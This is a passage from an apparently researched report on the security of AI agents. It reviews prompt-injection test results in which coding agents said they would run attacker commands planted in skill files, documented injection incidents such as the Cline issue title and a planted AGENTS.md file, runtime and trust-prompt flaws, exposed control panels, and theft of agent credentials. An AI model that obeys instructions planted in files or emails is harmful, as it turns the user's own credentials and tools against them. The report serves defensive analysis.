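Yang and colleagues count an agent as compliant if it says it will run the command, even if it never does. A separate check confirmed execution in only one of the 5,629 completed runs. They attribute this to the time limit and the restricted test environment, which often stopped the agent before the command finished. They treat the stated intention as the security failure. That is a sensible way to measure whether the text misled the model, but the 96% figure is not a rate of completed attacks.

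The figure for Qwen is also less certain than its narrow range suggests. One judge alone would have put its compliance at 22.4% and another at 94.8%, because Qwen often mentioned the command without clearly saying whether it would run it. One author reviewed 180 disputed Qwen transcripts without seeing the judges' votes and estimated 70.9% (confidence interval 65.6% to 75.7%), so the majority vote was probably about right.

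The agents explicitly recognised the danger in 1.99% of runs. In most of the other failed attacks, the agent either did not mention the command or mentioned it without committing to run it. In 74 runs, Qwen skipped the command as irrelevant to building a web application. When the command sent data out, Qwen complied in 38.5% of runs, compared with 95.5% for Gemini.

Yang and colleagues consider their rates a lower bound because they tried only one simple form of deception. But parts of the test made the agent more likely to comply. The user's request told the agent to review the available skills and carry out the necessary steps, and nobody had to approve its actions. Some of the commands only collected information about the computer, which a legitimate setup script might also do.

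The two models, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Plus, were not the strongest available by August 2026, and Google was already retiring Gemini CLI. Forever's October tests are more recent and cover two widely used agents, Codex and Claude Code. Forever tested Codex with the attacker's original file, mostly with a harmless program in place of the malware. For Claude Code, it wrote a different file, meant to redirect the agent's traffic and obtain a login token. Forever concluded that Claude was harder to fool, but it had asked the two agents to do different things, so the comparison is rough.

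| Test | Agent or model | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, August 2026 | Gemini CLI | The agent said it would run the command, or ran it | 95.5–96.1% |
| Yang and colleagues, August 2026 | Qwen Code | The agent said it would run the command, or ran it | 71.6–74.0% |
| Forever's October 2026 test, from David | Codex | The malware or its harmless substitute ran | More than 90% |
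| Forever's October 2026 test, from David | Claude Code | A login token leaked | About 50% |
| Anthropic's published results, November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | At least one injection worked in 1, 10 or 100 attempts | 4.7%, 33.6% and 63.0% |

A low success rate for single attempts can be misleading. In Anthropic's results from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, a single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time, but at least one of 100 attempts succeeded 63% of the time, which is a high rate for an attacker who can send 100 emails. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, an attacker would succeed at least once in ten attempts about 38% of the time, and in 100 attempts about 99% of the time. The measured rates are lower, particularly for 100 attempts, so some targets seem to resist repeatedly. These figures do not cover the newer models Anthropic has since released.

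Success rates in other studies vary widely. *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* cites SkillHarm, by Ning and colleagues, in which 86.3% of attacks with fixed malicious skills succeeded, compared with 69.3% for skills that changed after installation. It also cites Qu and colleagues, who put harmful code in the examples in skills' documentation and got past defences in 11.6% to 33.5% of cases. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* reports that the highest success rate in a study of 314 injections against GitHub Copilot and Cursor was 84%.

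These percentages depend on the model, the attacker's text, the user's request and the agent's permissions, so none of them is the chance that Larkfield's agent will comply with the next hostile email.

### Attacks seen in use

Far fewer attacks have been documented outside tests. Apart from malicious skills and software packages, three of the incidents above involved a hostile instruction aimed at a working agent: the issue title at Cline, the proposed CLAUDE.md change that Claude rejected, and the AGENTS.md file on the computer of Forever's customer. Only the attack on Cline is known to have succeeded. EchoLeak, Invariant's tool descriptions and Novee's findings were demonstrations by researchers.

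At least three incidents had an identifiable target, but that count leaves out some broader campaigns. webhosting.today notes that Unit 42 has seen prompt injections on live web pages, and the 31 companies Microsoft reported were trying to influence real users' assistants. Including malicious skills would add many more cases, since some of the skills Liu and colleagues confirmed as malicious also tried to manipulate the agent.

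Some attackers try to influence an agent's choices without giving it a direct order. The security firm ReversingLabs tracked a campaign called PromptMink, in which attackers wrote package descriptions designed to make coding agents find and select malicious software. According to an article on longform.social, the firm attributes the campaign to Famous Chollima, a North Korean group that raises money for the state by targeting cryptocurrency and financial technology developers and users.

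In a much larger search for hostile text, Common Crawl checked 584,107 llms.txt files and flagged ten as serious prompt injections. Six were false alarms, including blog posts that explained how language models work. The other four were real injections written as tests or jokes, including an instruction to become a catgirl. Another 102 files contained promotional instructions, such as to always recommend a product. The search relied on known phrases, so it could have missed subtler attacks, and it did not look for unclaimed package names.

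Attackers may have had little need for prompt injection while fake installation steps and stolen publishing tokens worked so well. Successful injections may also go unnoticed, because the agent uses its normal tools and the user's credentials. Forever noticed the AGENTS.md file only after its product blocked a package already on a list of known malware.

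## Flaws in the agent software and exposed control panels

A prompt injection fails if the model ignores it, but an attacker who finds a flaw in the runtime does not need to deceive the model. The runtime is ordinary software with a control interface, usually a web page or a network connection, that the owner uses to change settings, approve actions and give the agent work. At Larkfield, anyone else who got into this interface would have the agent's full authority.

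Attackers can get in if the agent's runtime fails to check who is giving a command. They can also exploit a coding agent that runs programs from a project folder before the user has agreed to trust the project. Some owners leave the control panel open to the internet, where strangers can look for missing passwords and unpatched flaws.

*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) categorises 470 advisories (notices of a security flaw) that researchers filed about OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026. Of these, 121 concerned the central gateway, including seven critical ones. An attacker who controls the gateway can reach everything connected to it. Another 119 concerned the connections to chat services. The recurring cause was that OpenClaw recognised permitted senders by details that people can change on those services, so a stranger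 could sometimes pass for the owner.

Only 11 of the 470 advisories concerned the text the model reads. This low count does not mean prompt injection is a minor problem, because OpenClaw does not accept prompt injection alone as a vulnerability. The total also reflects how many people were looking for flaws. A coordinated audit produced the first 73 advisories, and the pace rose as more researchers joined.

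Few of these flaws have a CVE, the public identifier many companies use to track what they need to fix. *ASTELD* (2026) reports just over ten published CVEs for OpenClaw in the five months after it became popular.

### A link that gave away control of OpenClaw

The best-known of the OpenClaw flaws, CVE-2026-25253, let an attacker take over an agent after its user clicked a link. OpenClaw's control page runs in the user's browser and stores the access token for the gateway. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), the page accepted a gateway address from a link without checking it, then connected and sent the token there. The attacker could use the token to enter the victim's real gateway, loosen its sandbox and tool restrictions, and run commands on the computer.

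Keeping the gateway off the internet did not prevent the attack, because the victim's own browser made the connection. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, rates the flaw's severity at 8.8 on the standard ten-point scale and dates the fix, version 2026.1.29, to 30 January. Bhardwaj also distinguishes the flaw from the supply-chain attacks that began the same week. Unlike the victims of ClawHavoc, users could lose control of an agent through this link without having installed any add-ons.

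The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* reported no confirmed widespread exploitation, although researchers had shown that a malicious page could capture the token within milliseconds. In spring 2026, the flaw was still not in the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws, according to Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026). Some attacks may have gone unnoticed, since an intruder using the owner's token would have looked much like the owner.

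### The mcp-remote connector

Some agents can connect only to tool servers on the same computer. The open-source program mcp-remote lets them use remote servers too. In July 2025, JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* disclosed that a hostile server could use this program to run commands on the user's computer. The flaw, CVE-2025-6514, exposed the user's disk, which a remote tool server normally cannot read.

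The mcp-remote flaw has a severity score of 9.6. An attacker could exploit it if the user connected to a malicious server or, according to SC Media's *Critical mcp-remote flaw could enable RCE when connecting AI clients*, by intercepting the connection from the local network. The flaw affected versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15, and version 0.1.16 fixed it. SecurityBrief Asia's *Critical mcp-remote flaw lets attackers hijack AI client systems* (2025) describes it as the first documented case in which an untrusted tool server could take full control of a user's machine in a realistic setting.

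MITRE's official record, *OS command injection in mcp-remote when connecting to untrusted MCP servers* (2025), lists exploitation as "none". That assessment dates from the day of disclosure, so it is weak evidence of what attackers did later.

### Coding agents and the trust prompt

Programmers often download projects written by strangers. A project folder can contain settings for a coding agent, including programs for the agent to start, so most coding agents ask whether the user trusts the folder. This protects the user only if nothing from the project runs before the user answers, and if the user understands what saying yes will allow.

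Claude Code failed on both counts in 2025. In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) describe three flaws they found for the security firm Check Point. The severity scores below come from ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerabilities in Claude Code Could Enable Remote Code Execution* (2026).

| Flaw | Cause | Severity | Reported to Anthropic | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project hooks | The trust prompt did not warn that accepting it would run the project's automatic commands | 8.7 | 21 July 2025 | 26 August 2025 |
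| CVE-2025-59536 | A project could approve its own tool servers, which started before the user answered the prompt | 8.7 | 3 September 2025 | 22 September 2025 |
| CVE-2026-21852 | A project could redirect Claude Code's traffic, including the user's Anthropic key, before the user answered | 5.3 | 28 October 2025 | 28 December 2025 |

Anthropic fixed the first flaw with a clearer warning. For the other two, it made Claude Code wait for the user's consent before starting tool servers or contacting the network. Anthropic made all the fixes before Check Point published its findings in February 2026. Check Point reported no attacks on real users.

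The flaw with the lowest score could affect the most people. A stolen key might belong to a workspace where a whole team stores files, and Check Point warns that a thief could read, change or delete those files and run up charges. The two flaws with higher scores gave access to one programmer's computer, although at a firm like Larkfield that computer might also hold the cloud key.

In May 2026 another security vendor, Adversa AI, argued in *TrustFall* that the remaining prompts were still too weak. It tested Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor's command-line tool and GitHub's Copilot CLI. In all four, a project's tool servers could start as soon as the user accepted the trust prompt, and "yes" was the default answer, so pressing Enter once was enough. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* points out that the attack did not require the model to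 do anything suspicious, so a better-trained model would not have stopped it.

Claude Code's prompt used to warn users about a project's tool servers and let them refuse the servers. According to Adversa AI, Anthropic removed that warning in version 2.1. It seems to be the warning Donenfeld and Vanunu saw after reporting their first flaw. If so, Anthropic partly undid its own fix.

Anthropic told Adversa AI that the behaviour was intentional. A user who says yes has agreed to trust the project, but people say yes many times, often just to read some code, and a general question about trust does not tell them that a program is about to start. Adversa AI told SecurityWeek that the problem was a convention shared by coding agents. Like Plugin4Shell, it affected competing products, so switching to another agent would not necessarily have helped.

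*Spring 2026 AI Coding Agent Vulnerabilities* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that Cursor versions before 2.5 also had a more conventional flaw, CVE-2026-26268, that let attackers run code.

Vendors and researchers sometimes disagree about what counts as a flaw. Phoenix Security's *Claude Code leak to vulnerability* describes three more CVEs in Claude Code. Phoenix found them after Anthropic accidentally published the program's source code on 31 March 2026. It scored their severity between 7.8 and 8.4, and raised one to 9.9 for automated build systems. Three days after receiving the reports, Anthropic closed two of them as "Informative", meaning it did not accept them as vulnerabilities.

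Anthropic argued that anyone able to carry out one of the attacks would already have enough control to run code. It said the other attack involved a feature that was working as designed, and that anyone who runs Claude Code unattended is responsible for deciding what to trust. It compared the feature to one in Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code. Phoenix, which sells software for managing vulnerabilities, accepted the comparison but replied that Git had added protections after a series of flaws in its version of the feature.

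Anthropic's argument is stronger for a programmer's own computer than for an automated build system, where a stranger may be able to propose a change to the project's settings and nobody sees a trust prompt. Adversa AI raised the same concern. The dispute also shows that a CVE number does not prove that the vendor accepts the flaw or plans to fix it.

### Flaws that attackers have used

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of flaws for which it has evidence of real attacks, and sets a deadline for federal agencies to fix each one. The catalogue includes flaws in several programs for building or running agents. Most of these programs are servers that companies share among many users.

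Two flaws in Langflow, a visual tool for building agents and other AI workflows, were added to CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog within five months. CISA added CVE-2026-33017 on 25 March 2026 and gave agencies until 8 April to deal with it. The flaw could let people build public workflows without logging in, which opened a way to inject code (GCVE, 2026). In August CISA added CVE-2026-9198, which also let attackers run code without an account. *U.S. CISA adds Langflow, Apache Tomcat, and N-able N-central flaws* (Paganini, 2026) lists its severity as 9.8.

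ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists versions 1.0.0 to 1.10.0 as affected by the second flaw. A company that promptly installed the March fix was therefore probably still running a version with the August flaw.

n8n, which automates tasks across different services and can include AI agents in them, entered the catalogue in March for CVE-2025-68613. Its developers had fixed the flaw in December, so the servers at risk were those whose owners had not updated. An attacker needed an account first, but could then run code with all of n8n's privileges, according to SC Media's *CISA adds n8n RCE flaw to list of known exploited vulnerabilities*.

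LiteLLM is a library that can also run as a central server for a whole company. It has three entries from 2026, none of them for the poisoned packages of March.

- CVE-2026-42208 has a severity of 9.3. Attackers began using it at the end of April, and CISA had listed it by 11 May, as Paganini (2026), in *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM*, reports.
- CVE-2026-42271 has a severity of 8.7 and let attackers inject commands, according to ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds BerriAI LiteLLM and Check Point Security Gateway Vulnerabilities*.
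- CVE-2026-59822 was in a group of seven flaws that CISA added in early September. It allowed callers to get around the login check on LiteLLM's MCP connection.

The September group also included Kestra, which runs automated workflows, and Starlette, a general framework for building web services in Python. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) presents these as attacks on AI infrastructure, a loose category, since many companies use both for work unrelated to agents.

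A catalogue entry confirms that someone exploited a flaw, but not how many victims there were or what the attacker took. CISA lists ransomware groups' use of the March Langflow flaw as unknown. The entries suggest that attackers prefer shared servers to personal agents. Attackers can find these servers by scanning the internet and often attack them without a user clicking anything. The entries may overstate this preference, because attacks on companies are more likely to reach investigators than the theft of one person's OpenClaw token.

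### Counts of exposed OpenClaw panels

By default, OpenClaw accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. For remote access, its documentation recommends an encrypted tunnel, according to *OpenClaw in the Wild* by Censys, a company that scans the internet. Larkfield's owner messages her agent through a chat service, so she doesn't need to expose the control page. If she wanted to change the agent's settings from home, though, opening the page to the whole internet might seem like the easy way. *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026) notes that these pages store keys for several AI services.

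Published counts of exposed installations differ more than twentyfold. Censys and the security-rating firm Bitsight have both published counts, and Cruz describes Bitsight's in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports a count from Bitsight's competitor SecurityScorecard, and *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster* reports a much higher one from the same firm. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) reports a later Censys scan. AI Insight Log's *250k+ OpenClaw Instances Exposed Online* describes a public list called the OpenClaw Exposure Watchboard.

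| Who counted | Period | Installations | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 31 January 2026 | 21,639 | Control pages with one of the project's two earlier names in the title |
| Bitsight | 27 January to 8 February 2026 | More than 30,000 | Installations seen at any point in the period |
| SecurityScorecard | February 2026 | 40,214 | Installations at 28,663 internet addresses |
| SecurityScorecard, later figure | February 2026 | More than 135,000 | A running total |
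| Censys, later scan | 31 March 2026 | 63,070 | Installations that answered on that day |
| Exposure Watchboard | Undated | 250,586 | Listed installations, each with a note of whether it was active |
| Reports cited in *ASTELD* | 2026 | About 500,000 | Installations described as facing the internet |

Timing explains some of the difference, since OpenClaw was spreading quickly in February. The scanners also used different methods to identify it. In January, Censys searched for pages titled "Moltbot Control" and "clawdbot Control", but the project had taken the name OpenClaw two days before the search, so Censys could have missed pages with the new name.

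A scan over two weeks includes computers that were online for only one afternoon, and it may count the same computer twice if its address changes. A running list can still include installations that their owners have shut down. Counting addresses instead of installations would have lowered SecurityScorecard's first total by 29%.

These differences make trends hard to measure. CyberDesserts says that exposure fell sharply after February as warnings spread, which is plausible. But the gap between SecurityScorecard's 135,000 and Censys's 63,070 may reflect their different methods as well as a change over time. Censys's own figures appear to show a rise from January to March, but it changed its method in between.

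### Exposed and compromised installations

An exposed installation is one that a stranger can reach, though it may still require a token for access. An attacker can get in only if the installation requires no credential, the attacker has stolen one, or the owner has left a flaw unfixed. Of the roughly 500,000 installations in *ASTELD*, about 15,000, or 3%, had a known flaw through which an attacker could directly run code. This figure does not measure how many were broken into.

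SecurityScorecard came closer to measuring harm when it linked 549 of the first 40,214 installations it found to earlier breach activity. Infosecurity Magazine takes this as a sign that attackers were already getting into systems through exposed agents. The link doesn't establish that, because an address's breach history may predate OpenClaw or come from a cloud customer who previously had the address. SecurityScorecard linked another 1,493 installations to known vulnerabilities but described 63% of all the installations it observed as vulnerable, so it evidently used more than one definition.

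Exposure counts also leave out some of the people at risk. CVE-2026-25253 worked against installations that no internet scan could find, so an owner who had kept the control page private still needed the January update.

Tool servers can be exposed too. In May 2026, Censys found 12,520 exposed servers at 8,758 addresses, according to Backlist's *Censys found 12,520 exposed MCP servers* (2026). They required no credentials, so anyone could connect. The danger depends on the tools each server offers. A company might deliberately open a server that searches its public manuals, but a server that could read Larkfield's mailbox would let a stranger read the firm's correspondence.

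## Theft of keys, tokens and passwords

Even if Larkfield's owner kept her runtime up to date and its control panel off the internet, a thief with a copy of her cloud key could do just as much damage. The key works from any computer, and the cloud company has little way to tell the thief's requests from the agent's.

An agent needs several credentials. To use a model, it needs either a subscription login or an API key, a string of characters that a service uses to identify a program and determine whom to bill. It also needs a credential for each service it works in, and the runtime may have its own, such as the token for OpenClaw's gateway. The agent often works when nobody is at the keyboard, so the runtime has to store all of these where it can get them without asking the user.

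### Where agents keep credentials

OpenClaw keeps most of its credentials in one folder on the user's computer. According to OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs*, the folder can contain gateway tokens, WhatsApp credentials and the logins for models and tool servers. It also holds transcripts of the agent's sessions, which can include passwords that someone pasted into a chat. OpenClaw recommends restricting the folder to the user's own account, but other programs running under that account can still read it.

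OpenClaw warns that an agent can read any unencrypted credential in a file it can open, so an attacker could get those credentials through a successful prompt injection. Users can replace stored keys with references to a password manager, but they have to do this for each credential, and it doesn't work for tokens that OpenClaw renews automatically.

Coding agents store login credentials in different ways. Codex saves them either in an unencrypted file, which OpenAI's *Authentication* tells users to treat like a password, or in the operating system's encrypted key store. Anthropic says Claude Code uses the key store on a Mac and a file restricted to the user's account on Linux and Windows. On Linux, that file also contains the access tokens for connected tool servers, according to SecretSpec's *Claude Code Stores OAuth Tokens in Plaintext*.

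| Where the credential is | Example | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Settings or login file | OpenClaw's folder, Codex's login file | Any program running as the user, including add-ons, and anyone who gets a copy or backup |
| Environment variable, a value the system passes to a program when it starts | An API key for an automated job | The runtime and usually the programs it starts, including scripts in skills |
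| System key store | Claude Code's login on a Mac | Programs that the entry's access rule allows |
| Provider's servers | Keys given to a hosted tool server | The provider, and anyone who breaks into its systems |

A key store helps only if its access rules are strict. In July 2026 the security firm Silverfort reported that any program running as the user could read Claude Code's login from the Mac key store without a password prompt. Anthropic's desktop application does prompt for a password when another program tries to read its login. Expert Insights' *Disputed Research Suggests Claude Code CLI Leaks Credentials On macOS* (2026) describes the dispute that followed.

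Anthropic closed Silverfort's report within 19 minutes, arguing that hostile code already running as the user could wait for the token to be used or capture the password from a prompt. That is true of malware that stays on the computer, but many infostealers run once, copy what they can and exit, and a prompt would probably stop those. Anthropic has said it is considering a stricter rule as an extra precaution, though it still doesn't regard the behaviour as a vulnerability.

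Keeping credentials on a provider's servers protects them from malware on the user's computer, but it puts many customers' keys in one place. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) describes a flaw its researchers found in Smithery, a company that hosts tool servers. The flaw exposed a token that gave control of more than 3,000 hosted servers and access to the keys of thousands of customers. GitGuardian presents this as a vulnerability it disclosed, not as a theft.

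### How long a stolen credential works

A second login factor, such as a code from a phone, makes a stolen password much less useful, but it does little to protect the credentials that agents use.

| Credential | How long it usually lasts | Does a second factor stop a thief? | How to cancel it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password | Until someone changes it | Usually | Change it |
| Session cookie, which a browser stores after login | Days to months | No | End all the account's sessions, since a new password may not do so |
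| API key | Until someone deletes it, unless it has an expiry date | No | Delete it at the service and create another |
| Access token | Minutes to a year, and a refresh token may renew it | No | Revoke the token, or the permission behind it |

A service creates a session cookie after the user has passed the password and second-factor checks, so a thief who loads the cookie into another browser can skip both, as IntelFusions' *AWS keys top the secrets infostealers steal, Wiz finds* (2026) explains. The same applies to the token a coding agent receives after its user logs in. OpenAI requires a second factor for Codex's cloud service if the account has a password login, but someone who steals the saved token doesn't have to log in.

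Access tokens often expire quickly, but the runtime may also store a refresh token, which it exchanges for new access tokens. Claude Code's refresh token works until someone revokes it, according to Silverfort. Claude Code can also create a one-year token for automated jobs. Anthropic limits this token to model requests, so a thief could use up the owner's allowance but couldn't get into connected accounts with it.

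Owners often fail to cancel leaked credentials. GitGuardian retested credentials that had leaked on GitHub and were working in 2022, and more than 64% of them still worked in January 2026. GitGuardian says this is because companies have copied the same key into many programs and are afraid that replacing it will break something.

### Infostealers and agent files

In early 2026, infostealers were already collecting agents' credentials by accident. The Hacker News reported in February that Hudson Rock, a firm that tracks this kind of malware, had found a case in which an infostealer copied a user's OpenClaw files from an infected computer. The thief got the private key that identified the user's device, the gateway token, and the agent's memory files, which Hudson Rock thought probably contained private messages and calendar entries.

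The thief could use the gateway token to connect to the agent remotely if the gateway was reachable over the internet. Hudson Rock did not report that this had happened. The malware had no component made for OpenClaw. Cybersecurity Help's *Infostealer malware targets OpenClaw AI agent files in first documented attack* describes the malware as a suspected variant of Vidar, a common infostealer, that was searching for files containing words like "token" and "private key".

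Hudson Rock expected criminals to start targeting agents deliberately, and they soon did. *Fake Claude Code, Real Malware* (Vincent and Rousseau, 2026), published in May, reproduces part of another infostealer's target list, which includes the files where two coding assistants, Cline and Continue.dev, keep their API keys. The list also covers more than 65 browsers, 175 wallet extensions and 100 desktop wallets, so this was an ordinary infostealer with a few AI tools added to its targets. Vincent and Rousseau, whose company Straiker sells security for AI agents, describe it more narrowly, as the first infostealer built specifically to steal such API keys.

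Two more reports followed in October. Coker (2026), in *New Aoki Infostealer Targets AI Coding Assistant Credentials*, reports the security firm Symantec's warning about Aoki, malware that steals keys and tokens from assistants including Claude and Gemini. Boero (2026), in *Alerte, un nouvel infostealer s’intéresse grandement à vos comptes et sessions Claude*, covers Check Point's discovery of Aokigahara, which looks for Claude, ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot sessions. The two firms may have found the same malware, since the names are so similar.

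AI keys are still a small part of what infostealers take. Wiz analysed secrets from infected computers and found that about 5% were for AI platforms, mostly OpenAI API keys. Amazon cloud credentials made up 46%, Google Cloud credentials 13% and GitHub tokens about 10%. The 5% understates the danger to people who use agents, because an agent like Larkfield's also needs a cloud key and a repository token.

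A programmer's computer can hold many credentials. GitGuardian analysed data from Shai-Hulud 2, malware that spread through npm packages in late 2025 and collected secrets from 6,943 machines. The data contained 33,185 different secrets, of which at least 3,760 still worked. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, so deleting one copy would have done little to protect it.

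GitGuardian writes that about 30% of the machines had more than ten secrets, but the counts in its online chart add up to 44%. 59% of the machines were build servers rather than personal computers. The malware didn't search the folders where agents store their memories, so GitGuardian thinks the real numbers are higher.

### Fake installation pages for Claude Code

An attacker can also get an infostealer onto a computer before its owner installs an agent. Programmers often install coding agents by copying a command from a website into a terminal. According to Vincent and Rousseau, criminals have since March 2026 built copies of those websites whose command also downloads malware.

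One such page was almost identical to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, and only its web address showed that it was fake. The attackers bought a Google advertisement that placed another of their pages above the genuine results. They also manipulated ordinary search results to make people looking for installation instructions more likely to find a fake page. Registry scans could not have caught these attacks, because the victims never used a registry.

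Straiker tracked 88 domains linked to this campaign or to others that overlapped it. More than 30 imitated Claude Code, and others imitated Google's NotebookLM and the JetBrains programming tools. Many were on free or cheap hosting services, where the attackers could replace a page soon after the host removed it. On 14 May, 32 were still active, including ten that had appeared on GitHub's hosting service in the previous four days. Straiker does not report how many people installed the malware.

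### Keys that developers publish by mistake

Developers regularly publish working keys, so thieves don't always need malware. GitGuardian found 1,275,105 leaked secrets for AI services on public GitHub in 2025, 81% more than in 2024. About 113,000 were keys for the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Across all services, it found 28.65 million new secrets, 34% more than in 2024.

GitGuardian gets these figures by scanning public code changes, which numbered 1.94 billion that year. It recognises many keys by their format and uses machine learning to find passwords and other secrets with no fixed format. For the types most prone to false alarms, it counts a secret only if a further check finds it valid. It also leaves out repositories with abnormally high leak rates, which could distort the totals.

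GitGuardian sells tools for finding leaked secrets, but its method is fairly careful, and it reprocessed data back to 2021 with its latest filter for false alarms. The 81% increase is less certain than the total because GitGuardian added 105 detectors in 2025, many for AI services, and some of the increase may come from recognising more kinds of key. The total doesn't measure how many keys thieves found, or how many could have cost their owners money.

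Tool servers are one new source of leaks. A user often has to give a tool server a key, and some official setup guides show the key written directly in the settings file. If that file is in a public repository, anyone can read the key. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in such files in 2025, and 2,117 of them worked when it checked, including some that gave access to databases.

In early 2026, GitGuardian found that OpenClaw users had mistakenly exposed more than 180 secrets in public copies of their agents' working folders. One gave access to a healthcare company's entire internal documentation, and another gave full control of a financial start-up's servers.

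Coding agents may also write secrets into code. In 2025, 3.2% of the public changes that Claude Code helped write exposed a credential, compared with 1.5% of all changes. For much of the year, Claude Code's changes were about twice as long as those written by people, which created more opportunities for mistakes. Its leak rate peaked in August and had fallen to about the human level by December.

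### Secrets exposed by skills

Skill developers have also published their own credentials. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied a random sample of 17,022 of the 170,226 skills on SkillsMP, a large marketplace. The researchers searched the files for signs of unsafe credential handling and ran 3,156 candidates in a sandbox with fake credentials. Three reviewers then examined the 1,427 that still looked suspicious.

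In the sample, 520 skills (3.1%) had confirmed problems. Reviewers judged 83 of these malicious, or about five per thousand sampled skills, which is close to the rates other careful counts have found. The other 437 exposed credentials through carelessness.

In 107 skills, the author had left a real secret in the files. One skill for collecting data from websites contained its author's session cookie, so everyone who used the skill sent requests from the author's account. If the rest of the marketplace is like the sample, about 1,070 of its skills contained such secrets.

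A more common mistake, found in 352 published skills, was leaving in debugging code that printed the user's credentials. An ordinary program's output usually stays on the user's screen or in a log, but an agent's runtime also passes it to the model. One skill for Google Workspace printed the user's access and refresh tokens.

Of the 520 skills, 466 (89.6%) leaked a credential while running in the sandbox. Chen, Zhang and colleagues present this figure as the share of leaked credentials that were immediately exploitable. But in most of these skills the credential went only into the program's output, and a thief would still need a way to get it out of the agent, such as a prompt injection. The researchers did not observe anyone stealing real credentials through these mistakes.

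They also found signs of AI-assisted development in 72% of the skills that contained an author's secret, and suggest that coding tools are spreading bad habits. This evidence would be stronger if they had also reported how many of the safe skills were written with AI, since many skill authors probably use AI.

After the researchers reported their findings, developers fixed 91.6% of the cases with hardcoded secrets, but the same secrets remained in more than 50 copies of the repositories under other people's accounts. Deleting a key from the original code doesn't cancel it, so the developer also has to revoke it at the service that issued it.

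### The open database at Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents that became popular in January 2026. Its founder said AI had written all of its code. On 31 January, researchers at Wiz found that anyone could read and change its database, because Moltbook had not set up the rules that restrict access to each table.

According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the database contained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million tokens for agents' Moltbook accounts. A thief could have used the tokens to post as any agent on the site, but not to get into the owner's mailbox or computer. The agents belonged to only about 17,000 people, who had registered about 88 each on average.

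The private messages were potentially more damaging, because some of the 4,060 conversations Wiz could read contained working credentials for other services, including OpenAI API keys in plain text. An attacker could therefore have used the site to steal keys that people had given their agents for other purposes. Anyone could also edit existing posts, which would have let an attacker put malicious instructions in front of thousands of agents.

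Moltbook's maintainer secured the database in several steps. The first fix came less than 90 minutes after Wiz sent its report, but Wiz found that strangers could still change posts, and later found more exposed tables. The maintainer finished the last fix about three hours after the report. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, had found the same problem independently. Wiz deleted the data it had collected and did not report any criminal use of the database.

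### What thieves do with stolen access

*Infostealers are hijacking Claude accounts at users’ expense* (Arntz, 2026) reports a warning from Anthropic that criminals were using stolen Claude session cookies to run models at the account owners' expense. *Hackers Are Stealing Claude Sessions* (Ofonagoro, 2026) notes that the thieves don't need the victim's password. *Infostealer Logs Expose Replayable AI Tokens That Can Bypass MFA* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes reusable AI tokens in infostealer logs, the bundles of data that the malware collects from each computer.

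The cost to the victim depends on the credential. A subscription's usage limits also restrict the thief, but a thief with an API key that has no spending cap can run up a large bill. The best-known estimate comes from the security firm Sysdig, which in May 2024 described attackers using stolen cloud credentials to run Anthropic's models and calculated that a victim could be charged more than $46,000 a day. That was a worst case in which the attacker used the account's full quota, and Sysdig did not report that anyone had received such a bill.

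Other attackers sell the access they steal. In a lawsuit made public in January 2025, Microsoft accused a group it calls Storm-2139 of using API keys stolen from Microsoft customers to reach OpenAI's image and text models on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft said the group had collected exposed credentials from public sources, resold the access and given buyers instructions for making harmful images, including fake intimate pictures of celebrities. A leaked key can therefore cost its owner money and link the owner's account to someone else's abuse.

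Cryptocurrency is easier to turn into cash. The malware from the fake Claude Code pages stole wallet data and installed a program that watched for copied wallet addresses and replaced them with the attacker's to redirect the victim's payments. It supported more than 20 cryptocurrencies. Vincent and Rousseau do not say how much it stole.

Finally, thieves can use a developer's credentials to publish malware under the developer's name, as they did with the repositories in the TrojanPony campaign. This can harm people who never exposed a key themselves. Trust Wallet, which makes a cryptocurrency wallet for the Chrome browser, said that Shai-Hulud 2 had probably exposed its developers' GitHub secrets in November 2025, including a key for publishing its extension. In late December an attacker used that key to release a malicious version, which stole about $8.5 million from 2,520 wallets. Trust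 Wallet could probably have prevented the losses by replacing the key in the month or so between its theft and its use.

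## Account takeover through connected services

The tool server that reads Larkfield's mail has never had the owner's password. When she set up the server, her mail provider opened a browser page asking whether it could read and send her mail, and she clicked "Allow". That click created an OAuth grant, which is a user's permission for one application to act in their account on another service. Agents reach many outside accounts through these grants, and criminals have both stolen them and tricked users into creating them.

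### From the consent screen to the token

Before OAuth, an application that needed someone's mail usually had to ask for the password and store it. It could then do everything the user could, and the user could stop it only by changing the password, which also cut off every other application. Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt (2026), in *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework*, a draft of the standard's next version, give these problems as the reason for using separate tokens. A typical grant works as follows:

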